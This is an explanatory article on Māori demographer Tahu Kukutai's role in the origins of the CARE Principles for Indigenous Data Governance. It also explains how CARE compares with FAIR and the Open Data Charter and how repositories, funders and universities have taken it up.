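# Tahu Kukutai and the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance

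## How the CARE principles were written and what Kukutai contributed

Tahu Kukutai is a Māori demographer and a professor at the University of Waikato in New Zealand. She studies how governments count Māori and other Indigenous populations, and who controls the resulting data. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance are a short international statement, first released in 2019, on how governments, researchers and archives should treat data about Indigenous Peoples. The acronym stands for Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics. Kukutai is not one of the statement's named authors, but she did much of the earlier work it draws on and was among the first to explain it in print.

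In *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai*, Kukutai (2025) described her career to the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the New Zealand Crown. Her tribal affiliations are Ngāti Tiipa, Ngāti Māhanga, Ngāti Kinohaku and Te Aupōuri. She holds a master's degree in demography from Waikato and a master's and a doctorate in sociology from Stanford. She has spent 25 years in population research, much of it on official datasets from New Zealand, Australia and the United States.

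### The terms

Indigenous data means data, information or knowledge, in any format, that is about, from or connected to Indigenous Peoples, their lands and their cultures. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020), which formally published the principles, applies the term to information about lands, resources and non-human life; records about persons, such as census and health files; and knowledge about a people as a whole, such as oral histories and the location of cultural sites. The term applies regardless of who collected the data, so it covers a government's count of a tribe's members as well as the tribe's own genealogies.

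Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous Peoples have inherent, collective rights over Indigenous data. Most privacy law protects individuals, so it offers little to a tribe whose sacred sites appear on a public map without anyone's name. Indigenous data governance is the set of rules and decisions through which a people exercises those rights, including over data that others hold. Governments, universities and other outside bodies hold most Indigenous data, so a claim to sovereignty would change very little if Indigenous Peoples had no say in those bodies' decisions.

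Both ideas draw on two older texts. The first is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2007. It does not bind states, but it affirms self-determination, and advocates argue that a people cannot govern itself without controlling the information it needs to do so. The second is OCAP (Ownership, Control, Access and Possession), which First Nations in Canada developed in the 1990s. The International Institute for the Sociology of Law's *International Law, the United Nations Declarations of the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* explains that under OCAP, First Nations own their data collectively, control the research that affects them, have access to data about themselves and keep custody of it.

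### From Canberra to Gaborone

The international network behind CARE took shape at a July 2015 workshop in Canberra hosted by the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, their slides for a talk in Los Angeles, Kukutai and Hudson (2017) gave the workshop's aims as sharing concerns and case studies across Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and building an agenda with UNDRIP as a lever. Kukutai and John Taylor wrote the workshop report for the Academy and then edited a book, *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Toward an Agenda*, published by ANU Press in 2016.

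The book contained work on the concept, critiques of official statistics, case studies from the four countries and chapters giving the view of national statistics offices. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *2025 Te Rangi Hiroa Medal* (2025), the New Zealand national academy's announcement of an award to Kukutai, describes the book as the first scholarly work to develop the concept. Maui Hudson, a Waikato researcher in Indigenous ethics, co-wrote a chapter, and Desi Rodriguez-Lonebear, a Northern Cheyenne scholar, wrote another. Both later helped to draft CARE.

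Māori researchers and practitioners at the Canberra workshop also came up with the idea for Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, according to the network, which held its inaugural meeting at Hopuhopu on 19 October 2015. Kukutai and Hudson are both founding members. In October 2018 the network issued a two-page brief of six principles, each with a Māori name. The University of Auckland's *Māori data sovereignty* explains them in English. *Kotahitanga* is "collective benefit". *Rangatiratanga* is authority, with control as its first element, and *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, includes ethics. *Whanaungatanga* covers obligations and accountabilities, which is close to what CARE would call responsibility.

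That is a striking overlap with a text drafted a month later, but it does not prove line-by-line borrowing, since OCAP already included control and almost any code of research conduct mentions ethics. Carroll and colleagues do, however, list the brief among their source documents, and they name Te Mana Raraunga first among the networks whose earlier work CARE builds on. They cite the brief only under the name of the network, which Kukutai helped to found, so her own share in the wording is unknown.

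The drafting took place under the Research Data Alliance (RDA), an international body that promotes the sharing of research data. The RDA had hosted a workshop on Indigenous data sovereignty in 2016 and then backed a standing interest group on the subject. The group's members saw a conflict between the push for open data and Indigenous control of data. So on 8 November 2018, during the International Data Week conference in Gaborone, Botswana, they held a workshop to write their own principles. The organisers were Hudson and Stephanie Russo Carroll, an Ahtna scholar at the University of Arizona and co-founder of the United States Indigenous Data Sovereignty Network.

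Carroll and Hudson's team first compared nine existing frameworks. Six came from Indigenous bodies or dealt with research on Indigenous Peoples: Te Mana Raraunga's brief, a 2018 communiqué from the Australian collective Maiam nayri Wingara, the US network's principles (then a draft), OCAP, a set of Métis research ethics principles, and the National Inuit Strategy on Research. The other three were the Open Data Charter (aimed at governments), the FAIR principles for scientific data, and STREAM, a list of properties for data as a commercial good.

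The participants sorted what they found by whether it was oriented towards data, people or purpose. All the frameworks addressed data, but the Indigenous ones put far more emphasis on people and purpose. The group judged that the mainstream texts already covered data well enough, so it concentrated on the other two. After settling on the four headings, the participants split into small groups to draft each principle and its sub-principles.

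The evidence places Hudson in Gaborone but does not show that Kukutai was there. Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* lists thirteen people at the drafting workshop, and she is not among them. The programme in Research Data Alliance's *IG International Indigenous Data Sovereignty* lists only Hudson as speaking for Te Mana Raraunga at the interest group's meeting the day before. *Te Mana Raraunga* (Hudson and Kukutai, 2018), a slide deck for another part of the same conference week, carries both their names, but being named as a co-author does not establish that she travelled to give the talk.

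### Oñati and the release

After Gaborone, the drafters sent the text to members of the national networks, Indigenous leaders, scholars and allies, and collected comments electronically and at presentations. One of the presentations was in July 2019, at a two-day workshop in Oñati, in the Basque Country, on international law, UNDRIP and Indigenous data sovereignty. Rodriguez-Lonebear convened the workshop with Maggie Walter, a palawa scholar at the University of Tasmania and a co-founder of Maiam nayri Wingara.

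Kukutai did attend this time, and *Pānui Ōkawa Mana Raraunga Iwi Taketake Oñati (ID-SOV)*, the Māori version of the workshop's communiqué, lists her among eighteen participants. According to the programme in the International Institute for the Sociology of Law's *International Law, The United Nations Declaration of the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2019), Carroll and Hudson presented the FAIR and CARE principles on the second morning. Kukutai spoke after the break on policy challenges for "data self-determination", and in the last hour of the day she led the discussion of next steps with Walter and Carroll.

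The participants, including Kukutai, formed the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) to link the national networks and speak for them internationally. They endorsed CARE, which the alliance agreed to host, but did not think that principles would be enough. According to GIDA, they concluded that UNDRIP was a necessary but insufficient basis for Indigenous data rights, and that Indigenous Peoples needed laws and regulations of their own design.

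GIDA, its website and the CARE principles all went public on 13 September 2019, twelve years to the day after the General Assembly adopted UNDRIP. The joint launch probably caused some of the later confusion over credit. OpenGov Asia, a news outlet on government technology, reported that Kukutai and Hudson had helped to launch GIDA and that GIDA had published "its CARE Principles" as a first step. Both statements are accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the two Waikato researchers wrote the principles together, when only Hudson helped write them.

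Kukutai's own account of CARE came soon afterwards in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2020), a chapter she wrote with Carroll and Walter for *The Indigenous World 2020*, the yearbook of the International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs (IWGIA). It appeared before the formal paper, and Kukutai's biography is listed first of the three. They define sovereignty as the right to "own, control, access and possess" data, using the four OCAP terms as verbs. They introduce CARE as a framework to operate alongside FAIR, describe each principle in about a sentence, and call GIDA its "mandated steward". Their notes credit the text to the RDA interest group.

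The chapter also discusses a live dispute over New Zealand's 2018 census, in which fewer than 70 per cent of Māori returned individual forms. Stats NZ, the national statistics office, filled much of the gap with records that other government agencies held, and Te Mana Raraunga publicly questioned whether Stats NZ had free, prior and informed consent to do so. The chapter does not apply the CARE principles to the case one by one. But the case shows that when Kukutai wrote about control, she was concerned about one public agency reusing data that people had given to another, at least as much as about the conduct of foreign scientists.

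### The 2020 paper and the question of credit

The *Data Science Journal* published the formal paper on 4 November 2020, nearly nine months after receiving it. Kukutai is not among its fourteen authors. According to their contribution statement, Carroll was the primary author and "coordinated and participated extensively in the drafting and editing" of the principles. Hudson, the senior author, was significantly involved in drafting both the principles and the manuscript. Ibrahim Garba had a large part in the manuscript, and Jane Anderson supplied a case on implementation. The statement lists the other ten together as having taken part in the initial workshop, edited or commented on the manuscript, or both.

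The CARE article thanks Kukutai and fourteen other individuals for "comments, edits, and suggestions", along with the Oñati workshop. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance prints the same list beneath the principles, which suggests that the thanks cover the text of CARE as well as the article about it. Neither list shows what any one person proposed or whether the drafters adopted it.

The contribution of her published work is easier to document. Carroll and colleagues cite at least seven items that she wrote, co-wrote or co-edited, from the Canberra workshop report to a 2019 article on the spread of data collection in New Zealand. They cite the 2016 book when they define Indigenous data sovereignty. They also cite its introduction, by Kukutai and Taylor, and two of its other chapters for the claim that Indigenous worldviews centre on people and purpose. The Gaborone group used that same focus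 to distinguish CARE from the mainstream frameworks. The citations do not show that she helped draft the principles, but they are good evidence that the drafters were working with ideas she had helped to spread.

The paper's author list is an imperfect guide to who wrote the principles, so Kukutai's absence from it doesn't rule out a contribution. Of the thirteen people at the Gaborone workshop, all but Jan Chapman became authors of the paper, while Garba and Anderson became authors without appearing on the workshop list. The contribution statement also doesn't distinguish between attending, editing and commenting for ten of the authors, so some of them may have shaped the wording no more than the people in the acknowledgements did. But Kukutai is missing from the workshop list as well, and calling her a drafter of CARE would require a source that says she was one.

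Sources also disagree about which institution developed the principles. Carroll and colleagues credit the RDA interest group and say the text relied on voluntary contributions from three national networks, including Te Mana Raraunga. According to a GIDA communiqué reproduced in Native Nations Institute's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), GIDA itself developed and published the principles in 2019. GIDA did not exist when the group met in Gaborone. But if one accepts the communiqué's account, every founder of GIDA, including Kukutai, also seems to be a founder of CARE.

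Those closest to the work have been more careful about authorship. The biographies in Te Mana Raraunga's *The People Involved* describe both Hudson and Kukutai as founding members of the Māori network and of GIDA, but only Hudson as a co-author of CARE. Kukutai listed the same two memberships in the career summary she gave the Waitangi Tribunal in December 2025, and did not claim to have written the principles.

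## What CARE asks and how it differs from FAIR

In the text the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released in 2019, each of the four principles has a short explanation and three numbered sub-principles. Some of these sub-principles are duties on governments, researchers and archives, while others are rights of Indigenous Peoples that anyone holding the data has to respect.

### The four principles

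Collective benefit means that data systems must let Indigenous Peoples gain from the data. Under C1, on inclusive development and innovation, governments and institutions have to support Indigenous nations in using and reusing data for development of their own choosing. Under C2, on governance and citizen engagement, communities should have data that help them plan, run and evaluate services and understand how outsiders' policies affect them. C2 also endorses the ethical use of open data, so CARE does not oppose openness as such. Under C3, on equitable outcomes, communities should share fairly in any value created from their data. The National Academies' *Engaging Scientists in Central Asia on Life Science Data Governance Principles* (2024) describes a case where this did not happen. Scientists developed an antimalarial compound from information gained from Indigenous communities in French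 Guiana, and their patent gave those communities no credit.

Authority to control is probably the most demanding principle for outside organisations that hold Indigenous data. A1 recognises collective as well as individual rights to free, prior and informed consent, for both the collection and the use of data. A health survey may therefore need consent from the participants' nation as well as from each participant. A2, "data for governance", entitles Indigenous nations to the data they need to govern themselves, so a ministry that holds such data has to give them access. A3, "governance of data", gives them the right to write their own protocols and to take the lead in decisions about stewardship and access.

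The responsibility principle requires anyone working with Indigenous data to publicly share evidence of how the work supports self-determination and collective benefit. R1 requires relationships of respect, reciprocity and trust, as defined by the Indigenous people concerned. R2 adds a duty to support data literacy, a trained Indigenous workforce and digital infrastructure in return for using the data. R3 calls for resources to produce data grounded in Indigenous languages, worldviews and experience.

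The ethics principle makes the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous Peoples the primary concern at every stage, from collection to reuse. Under E1, data should not stigmatise Indigenous Peoples or describe them by what they lack, and they should be the ones to judge harms and benefits. Under E2, on justice, researchers must address imbalances of power and include representatives of the relevant communities. Under E3, on future use, metadata (the descriptive record attached to a dataset) should state where the data came from, their purpose, and any limits on secondary use, including consent.

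E3 is the only sub-principle that specifies what a data manager should write in a record, and a curator can't satisfy most of the others by editing a file. The text is also vague about who speaks for a people. It refers to "Indigenous Peoples and governing bodies", but has no procedure for a dataset that covers several nations, or for a community that disagrees with its leaders. CODATA (2025), an international committee on research data, published a conference participant's account of how hard the question can be in practice. The participant asked a presenter whether his institute, the government or the Indigenous peoples themselves owned the Indigenous knowledge that his projects in Taiwan generated, and got no clear answer.

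### FAIR, and what the drafters thought it left out

The FAIR principles began as a response to how hard it was to find and reuse scientific data. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, described a researcher who wants to compare results on one microbe's genes with other people's. The researcher doesn't know where to look, whether the formats match or whether the licence permits reuse, and finding out can take weeks of specialist work. The group behind FAIR, which grew out of a 2014 workshop in Leiden, wanted software as well as people to be able to find and use data without that effort.

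Findable data have a permanent, unique identifier and a rich description in a searchable index. Data are accessible if a person or program can use the identifier to retrieve them through a standard protocol, which may include a check on who is asking. The description should stay available even if the data disappear. Interoperable data use shared formats and vocabularies, so a computer can combine them with other datasets. Reusable data come with enough information about their origin and licence for someone unfamiliar with them to use them properly.

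FAIR does not address who should decide about the data or who should benefit from them. The drafters in Gaborone classed FAIR's concerns under data and wrote CARE to address people and purpose. According to Carroll and colleagues, they wanted to honour FAIR while ensuring that data were shared on Indigenous terms, and to replace "regulated consultation" with relationships based on shared values. An outside literature survey, *How to Define the Quality of Data?* (2025), similarly describes FAIR as concerning the data themselves and their relation to systems and users, and CARE as mainly concerning relations with users and society.

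CARE and FAIR overlap more than the drafters' sorting suggests. Rainie (the same Stephanie Carroll), Kukutai and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 book chapter, *Issues in Open Data*, that choices about what to count and how to group people reflect the values of whoever makes them. A census file can have perfect identifiers and formats and still use categories that the people in it would reject. CARE's drafters addressed this part of the data in R3 and E1 rather than leaving the data side entirely to FAIR.

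The two sets also differ in how institutions adopt them. Wilkinson and colleagues let data publishers adopt the FAIR principles gradually and in any combination, whereas Carroll and colleagues hold that data governance must address all four CARE principles. A researcher working alone at a desk can usually assess a dataset against FAIR. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, contrast this with CARE, which requires engaging with people about the intended uses.

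### A worked example

In a fictional case, a university botanist spends two summers recording plants on a tribe's land. Her file has 600 entries, each with a species, a date, a photograph and exact coordinates. For 40 of the species, she has added notes on medicinal uses that elders described to her.

She first makes the file FAIR. She deposits it in a repository, which gives it a permanent identifier, and adds keywords, standard species names and coordinates in a common format. She chooses a licence that lets anyone reuse the file with credit. FAIR did not require an open licence, but nothing in it prompted her to ask the tribe. A drug company's software can now find the elders' notes and download them in seconds.

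Then she goes through the CARE principles with the tribal council. Under collective benefit, she asks what the tribe could do with the records. Its land office wants them for planning controlled burns, so she supplies maps the office can use. The new terms also give the tribe a share of any commercial income. Under authority to control, the council approves a public species list with locations blurred to ten-kilometre squares. It removes the elders' notes from the public file and will decide on requests for the full version. Under responsibility, she trains two of the tribe's staff to maintain the file and publishes a yearly account of who has used it and what the tribe gained. Under ethics, she and the council consider future harm before release, such as collectors using exact coordinates to dig up rare plants.

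| | FAIR, with an open licence | FAIR and CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Species, dates, format, collector, licence | The same, plus the tribe, the purpose, the consent given and the office that decides on requests |
| Access | Anyone can download everything | Public species list with blurred locations; full file on application |
| Reuse | Any purpose, with credit to the botanist | Purposes the council has approved, with credit to the tribe and a share of commercial income |

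Naming the deciding office in the metadata follows a recommendation by Carroll, Herczog and colleagues that datasets mixing Indigenous and other data should have machine-readable provenance and identify whom a user must approach for consent. The second version of the file is still FAIR, since its identifier, formats and vocabulary are unchanged. But it takes more work to manage, and an ecologist mapping a rare species across a continent now has to apply for the exact coordinates.

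### The Open Data Charter as a test

FAIR lets data holders decide whether to give the public access, but the Open Data Charter, which governments, civil society groups and experts developed in 2015 for government data, does not. The Charter's *ODC Principles* defines open data as data that anyone may freely use, reuse and redistribute, "anytime, anywhere". New Zealand's government had adopted the Charter by the time Kukutai and her colleagues wrote about it in 2019, so for her it was already domestic policy.

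The Charter's six principles are that data should be open by default; timely and comprehensive; accessible and usable; comparable and interoperable; for improved governance and citizen engagement; and for inclusive development and innovation. The last two are almost word for word the titles of CARE's C2 and C1. The Charter was one of the frameworks the drafters considered, so they very likely took the phrases from it, but they changed who benefits. The Charter describes open data as "by its nature" an equitable resource that empowers everyone, although it concedes that a digital divide limits who can use it. C1 obliges governments to support Indigenous nations in particular.

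Two accounts of how the Charter fits with CARE differ in tone. In their chapter for IWGIA, Kukutai, Carroll and Walter matched the second, third and fourth Charter principles to FAIR, and the fifth and sixth to collective benefit. They wrote that "open by default" was in "direct conflict" with authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Carroll and colleagues, in the formal paper later that year, wrote only that "open by default" does not map directly onto FAIR or CARE. They added that CARE could help refine the principle by giving Indigenous Peoples a role in decisions and protecting data at their request. The chapter similarly ends with CARE informing how governments apply the principle. Carroll co-wrote both texts, so the chapter's stronger wording can't be attributed to Kukutai alone.

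The chapter's wording fits the Charter better. The Charter accepts that there are "legitimate reasons" for withholding some data, and it protects privacy, security, confidentiality and intellectual property. It also recognises that citizens may influence the use of their own personal data. But these provisions concern individuals or the state, and Rainie, Kukutai and colleagues objected that the Charter does not address group privacy. A government could treat a tribe's refusal as a legitimate reason, which would greatly reduce the conflict. Even so, the Charter requires officials to justify keeping data closed, while under A1 they need consent before using the data at all.

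The third principle is also a problem, although the IWGIA chapter pairs it with FAIR. Signatories agree to release data under an unrestrictive licence and without mandatory registration, so a tribe could not set conditions on its data or find out who had downloaded it. The botanist's second file would not meet this principle, although it would pass a FAIR assessment.

Rainie, Kukutai and colleagues also doubted that publishing data improves governance by itself. They gave the example of figures showing more chronic disease among Indigenous people in cities than in remote communities. Officials could use the figures to cut remote services, when those services may already have been so poor that sick people had to move to the city. The Charter's organisation has since softened its language. Its *Who We Are* gives its mission as opening data "while protecting the rights of people and communities",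 but its vision is still data that are open by default.

### The open-science objection

If a community can refuse access to data, other researchers may be unable to check a published result, combine the data with their own, or reuse them instead of collecting more. Alpaslan-Roodenberg, Anthony and colleagues (2021), a group of archaeologists, geneticists, anthropologists and curators from 24 countries, made the argument about checking most firmly in *Ethics of DNA Research on Human Remains*. They hold that scientists cannot ethically join a study without a guarantee that the data will be available to verify its findings. They also hold that nobody with a stake in the results may stop a qualified researcher from re-examining them, and that this applies equally to museums, the original researchers and Indigenous groups. They add that reusing data spares human remains from further sampling.

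The same group would give communities considerable power at other points. It says researchers must accept a community's refusal before a study begins, and may agree to limit other kinds of reuse where full openness could cause harm. The group's doubts about an Indigenous-centred framework partly concern places such as West Eurasia, where claims of local origin have fed xenophobia and genocide. The argument about checking still applies to a living tribe's health records, although those doubts do not.

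FAIR is meant to help programs find and combine data from many sources, but a program that searches hundreds of datasets cannot negotiate with hundreds of councils. An analyst in a hurry may leave Indigenous data out, and Carroll, Herczog and colleagues accept that such omissions bias the results. They propose automating the step where a user seeks consent, which would speed up requests but not the councils' decisions.

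Defenders of CARE can reply that restricted data are compatible with FAIR. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that a holder of highly sensitive data can achieve a high degree of FAIRness by publishing rich metadata and clear rules for access, without publishing the data. *Workflow for health-related and brain data lifecycle* also explains that accessible data need not be strictly open. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks CARE contradicts FAIR, and it supports the drafters' claim that the two are complementary. But a researcher whose application the council rejects still can't use the data.

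Scientists also already accept controlled access. *Rights, interests and expectations* (Hudson et al., 2020), an article on genomic data that Kukutai co-authored, cites UK Biobank and dbGaP, a US database of genetic and health data. Both require researchers to apply to a committee. Hudson et al. propose extending this practice so that Indigenous communities decide whether their genomic data are public or available on request. They argue that unrestricted access removes any need to keep consulting a community, and that poor consultation in the past probably partly explains why so few Indigenous people take part in genomic studies. According to a speaker in the National Academies proceedings, some communities now forbid genomic research outright, so controlled access may be the only realistic way for researchers to get data from them.

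Alpaslan-Roodenberg and colleagues recommend dbGaP as a model too, so the dispute is mainly over who decides on applications. They cite Hudson et al. as one source of the suggestion that Indigenous groups could manage access after publication, but reject it for researchers who want to re-check the original findings. In those cases, they argue, a body with no interest in the outcome should manage access. CARE contains no exception for re-checking. A people could agree to re-examination when it first consents to a study, which would satisfy both sides in many cases. But it may later change its mind, and *Indigenous peoples and local communities as partners* describes research guidelines in Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United States that provide for collective withdrawal of genomic samples. If a people withdraws its samples and data after publication, nobody can fully repeat the analysis.

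University openness policies can also be an obstacle. *Navigating university openness in research policy inconsistent with Indigenous data sovereignty* (Wick et al., 2024) recommends that these policies explicitly recognise tribal rights to self-determination and research sovereignty, and that universities write them in consultation with Indigenous governments.

CARE conflicts with FAIR itself over metadata. FAIR can accommodate closed data because the description stays public. Dataverse, a widely used repository program that Wilkinson and colleagues give as an example, always publishes the metadata even when the data are restricted. Hudson et al. want communities to decide on the metadata as well. For a sacred site or a medicinal plant, a rich public description may disclose what the community wants to protect. A sparse entry with a contact address would be a reasonable compromise, but it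 would make the data harder to find. If a community wants no public entry at all, its data cannot be findable.

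## CARE in data repositories and funders' policies

Organisations have adopted CARE to different degrees. Some cite the principles in a policy or paper, and others recommend them to researchers and staff. An organisation could also require them, so that a researcher who ignored them would lose a grant or be unable to deposit data. A few organisations have changed how they handle data, for example by letting a community decide who may open a file. These steps don't always happen in that order. For example, an archive may follow CARE fully in handling data without mentioning it, and a university may require compliance but never check.

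SciDataCon's *The CARE Data Maturity model in practice* (2025) is the programme entry for a conference session by GIDA members and colleagues. One abstract describes CARE as "a leading resource" for policy on Indigenous data, while another, with some of the same authors, describes the principles as "underutilised". The scale helps to reconcile these descriptions, since both can be true if most organisations stop at citing or recommending the principles.

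### Early adopters and international texts

The 2020 paper that formally published CARE named the RDA, the Smithsonian Institution and the Open Data Charter as early adopters. The Charter's working group had hosted a conversation about the principles, which barely counts as citing them. The RDA had formally affiliated with GIDA, partly to promote CARE among its members. This amounts to a recommendation, but an RDA interest group wrote the principles, so it is weak evidence of uptake elsewhere.

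In December 2019, three months after the release of CARE, the Smithsonian issued Directive 609 on access to its digital collections. O'Brien, Duerr and colleagues (2024), in *Earth Science Data Repositories*, describe the directive as a set of restriction categories, with guidelines for recording each restriction and an outline of which staff are responsible. One category covers traditional knowledge that a community keeps to particular clans, or that could harm the community if outsiders saw it.

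But the 2020 paper did not attribute the directive to CARE. Its passage on the Smithsonian mostly concerned plans: the directive was an opportunity to bring CARE into the institution's open-access policy, and work would soon begin on "Collection CARE Notices" for its catalogue. Notices of that kind now exist. Belarde-Lewis, Littletree and colleagues (2024) report in *Centering Relationality and CARE for Stewardship of Indigenous Research Data* that their project at the University of Washington was exploring how to use them with research data. That doesn't establish that the Smithsonian put them in its own catalogue, so for CARE itself, the Smithsonian belongs at the level of citing, with plans for more.

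According to the SciDataCon abstracts, CARE informed several policies, including UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science and the code of ethics of the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS). The claim comes from CARE's own promoters, and "informed" could mean that a policy borrowed an idea or that it named CARE as a standard. UNESCO's recommendation doesn't bind governments, so even an explicit endorsement of CARE in it would only be a recommendation. The influence between CARE and the AIATSIS code seems to run both ways, since GIDA's 2025 communiqué lists the code among the Australian texts that users of CARE should consult. A researcher in Australia may therefore meet many of CARE's requirements through the code, whether or not it mentions CARE by name.

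Di Donato (2025), of an Italian institute for computational linguistics, argues that CARE offers useful insight but is "not indispensable", because the UNESCO Recommendation and its definition of open science already include the same concern for context, communities and their needs. If that is right, a university could follow some of the CARE principles without adopting CARE. But a general commitment to begin with a community's needs gives a curator less guidance than CARE's instruction to record provenance, purpose and limits on reuse in the metadata.

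A working group at the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, set out to write a recommended practice for the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues expected it to appear in 2025. IEEE recommended practices are advisory, but O'Brien and colleagues link tracking provenance to three CARE sub-principles (A2, E2 and E3). A repository that followed the document would therefore be carrying out part of CARE even if it did not cite the principles.

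### What a repository would have to do

The same study contains the most detailed attempt to turn CARE into tasks. Over three years, about 40 members of Earth Science Information Partners (ESIP) met with 17 members of the Collaboratory for Indigenous Data Governance in open online meetings of four to fifteen people. ESIP is a network of data professionals from more than 120 organisations, and the Collaboratory develops research and policy on Indigenous data sovereignty.

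They began by listing several hundred repository activities, drawn from certification rules, a scheme for assessing FAIR and the practices of ESIP's members. They soon dropped every activity that did not support CARE, since other groups were already working on FAIR. Collaboratory members then explained each principle in 10 to 14 hours of meetings over 18 months, while the repository managers tried to apply it to datasets they knew. Finally, the two groups matched the remaining activities to CARE's sub-principles. Where they disagreed, the Collaboratory's view prevailed.

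The resulting list covers four areas of a repository's work. The paper gives the total as 47 activities, but 46 appear in the text.

| Area | Examples of recommended activities | Links to CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Learn which treaties and laws apply; find out whether a dataset needed a collection agreement; decide whether to restrict or blur it | 29 |
| Outreach | Announce that the repository holds Indigenous data; put Indigenous representatives on the advisory board; agree acceptable uses with communities | 21 |
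| Protocols | Ask depositors for permits and agreements; write a procedure for contacting communities; plan for the data if the repository closes | 27 |
| Technology | Restrict parts of a dataset; log who gets access; show conditions of use on the dataset's web page | 45 |

Of the 122 links, 41 are to authority to control, 38 to ethics, 25 to responsibility and only 18 to collective benefit. The sub-principles on tribal governance, capacity building and past injustice have five to eight links each. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these needs may require more complex solutions than a repository can provide. A repository could therefore complete most of the list and still bring a community little benefit. The exact counts should be read loosely, though, because they depend on how the group divided the tasks. For example, it merged several metadata jobs into one activity, which therefore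 has many links.

The paper presents the list as a way to start conversations and says it was not an empirical survey. The list is therefore better evidence of what informed people think repositories should do than of current practice. Carroll and Hudson, who organised the Gaborone drafting workshop, are among the fourteen authors, so it is not an outside assessment of CARE.

### Labels and Notices

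Several of the activities rely on tags from Local Contexts, an initiative that helps Indigenous communities assert authority over collections and data. Communities apply Labels to state their own conditions for use and sharing, while institutions apply Notices to acknowledge that Indigenous rights or interests exist, often before they have worked out the details with the right community. Traditional Knowledge Labels and Notices cover cultural material, and Biocultural ones cover genetic resources and biological data.

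ESIP's members found that attaching a Label to a dataset involves at least three jobs, which fall to staff with different skills. Someone has to consult the community about which Labels belong on which data. Someone else has to check whether the repository's metadata format can hold a Label, and where. A programmer then has to make the Label appear on the web page where users find the dataset. These jobs touch many of the CARE sub-principles, although attaching a Label seems to concern only future use (E3) when it is treated as a single task.

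Software can help with some of this, but it can't consult communities. According to the British Library conference programme *Day 2 Wednesday, 22 October* (2025), the Local Contexts Hub lets communities customise Labels and generates tags that institutions can add to their existing catalogues. Until a shared format for Indigenous metadata is ready, O'Brien and colleagues advise repositories to put a community's conditions in their existing fields for licences and usage terms.

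A Label also doesn't restrict access, so anyone who can download the data can ignore its conditions. O'Brien and colleagues concede that once data are public, it is practically impossible to know how people use them. For stronger protection, a repository has to control access. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center does this for the Gwich'in Place Names Atlas by forwarding access requests to the community for approval. CARE cannot have caused this practice, because the published account of the atlas dates from 2017, a year before the Gaborone workshop. The Center's programme for Arctic local knowledge has an advisory board made up entirely of Indigenous representatives, which is practical because the programme works solely with Indigenous communities.

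Giving data back is harder still, because the repository has to transfer the files and their metadata, delete every copy on its servers and backups, redirect the permanent identifiers to a notice that the data were returned, and make sure the change reaches every catalogue that copied the record.

### Certification and funding

The usual certification schemes for repositories check whether an archive is trustworthy and sustainable. Many Earth science repositories have a certificate or are seeking one. O'Brien and colleagues found that certification leaves out the responsibilities that CARE creates, although some of its requirements overlap with the steps they list for repositories.

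A recent revision of CoreTrustSeal, one of the most widely used repository certificates, does not seem to add CARE. Podloucká (2026), in *Zpráva ze služební cesty*, a Czech librarian's report on a curation conference, summarises the main changes for 2026 to 2028. They cover active preservation, outsourcing, the removal of old data, and evidence of actual practice in place of ambitious policy statements, but not Indigenous data. The demand for evidence would be useful if the scheme ever included CARE, because a repository could not pass just by citing the principles.

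Funders could do more than certifiers because they act at the start of a project. Researchers usually bring their data to a repository near the end, when it is too late to ask whether a community wanted the study. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want CARE included in the templates for data management plans, in which applicants explain how they will store and share data. They also argue that repositories would have less to check if funders required and enforced collaboration with Indigenous communities before awarding money. They cite the US National Science Foundation's 2024 proposal guide as an example but do not say that it names CARE, so it illustrates a related rule rather than adoption of the principles.

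British funders' data services mention the CARE principles. NERC Environmental Data Service's *CARE principles and Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, a help page from a Natural Environment Research Council service, presents CARE as a set of principles for scientists to apply. UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* explains them to social scientists and suggests that their emphasis on benefit, responsibility and control is relevant beyond Indigenous data. Both pages are guidance, so they only recommend CARE. Applicants would be bound by it only if a funder wrote it into the terms of a grant.

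Universities use similar and sometimes firmer language. Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles* says that staff and students who generate, manage, store or archive Indigenous data "should be aware of and follow" CARE. This sounds almost like a requirement, but it remains advice unless the university ties it to something researchers need, such as ethics approval.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that repositories require depositors to supply any agreement made with a community when they deposit data. If no agreement is supplied, the repository could reject the data or help to work one out. They also offer a weaker option, in which depositors only confirm that all agreements are in place. This would take almost no work to run, but it would affect only researchers who already knew they needed an agreement.

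### Why it is hard to put into practice

CARE's wording is broad, and people who work with data complain they don't know how to apply it. Belarde-Lewis and colleagues brought together 24 scholars, librarians and Indigenous community members in Seattle in June 2022 to discuss how libraries could apply the principles to research on language and culture. An Indigenous library worker described institutions that want a single copyright holder for a song when the community has a different, older understanding of ownership. The worker wanted Indigenous ethics to be the standard, "not sprinkled on".

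Another exchange in Seattle concerned whom to consult. A librarian asked a scholar of Cherokee ecological knowledge whether the tribe had an archive or planned to build one. The scholar said no, and added that the question was complicated because this was family knowledge. A curator who took "authority to control" to mean the tribal government's authority might give that government the material against the family's wishes. The workshop was small, and the scholars who presented cases were already committed to ethical work with communities, so it can't show how common such problems are. They did arise, however, even among well-meaning experts.

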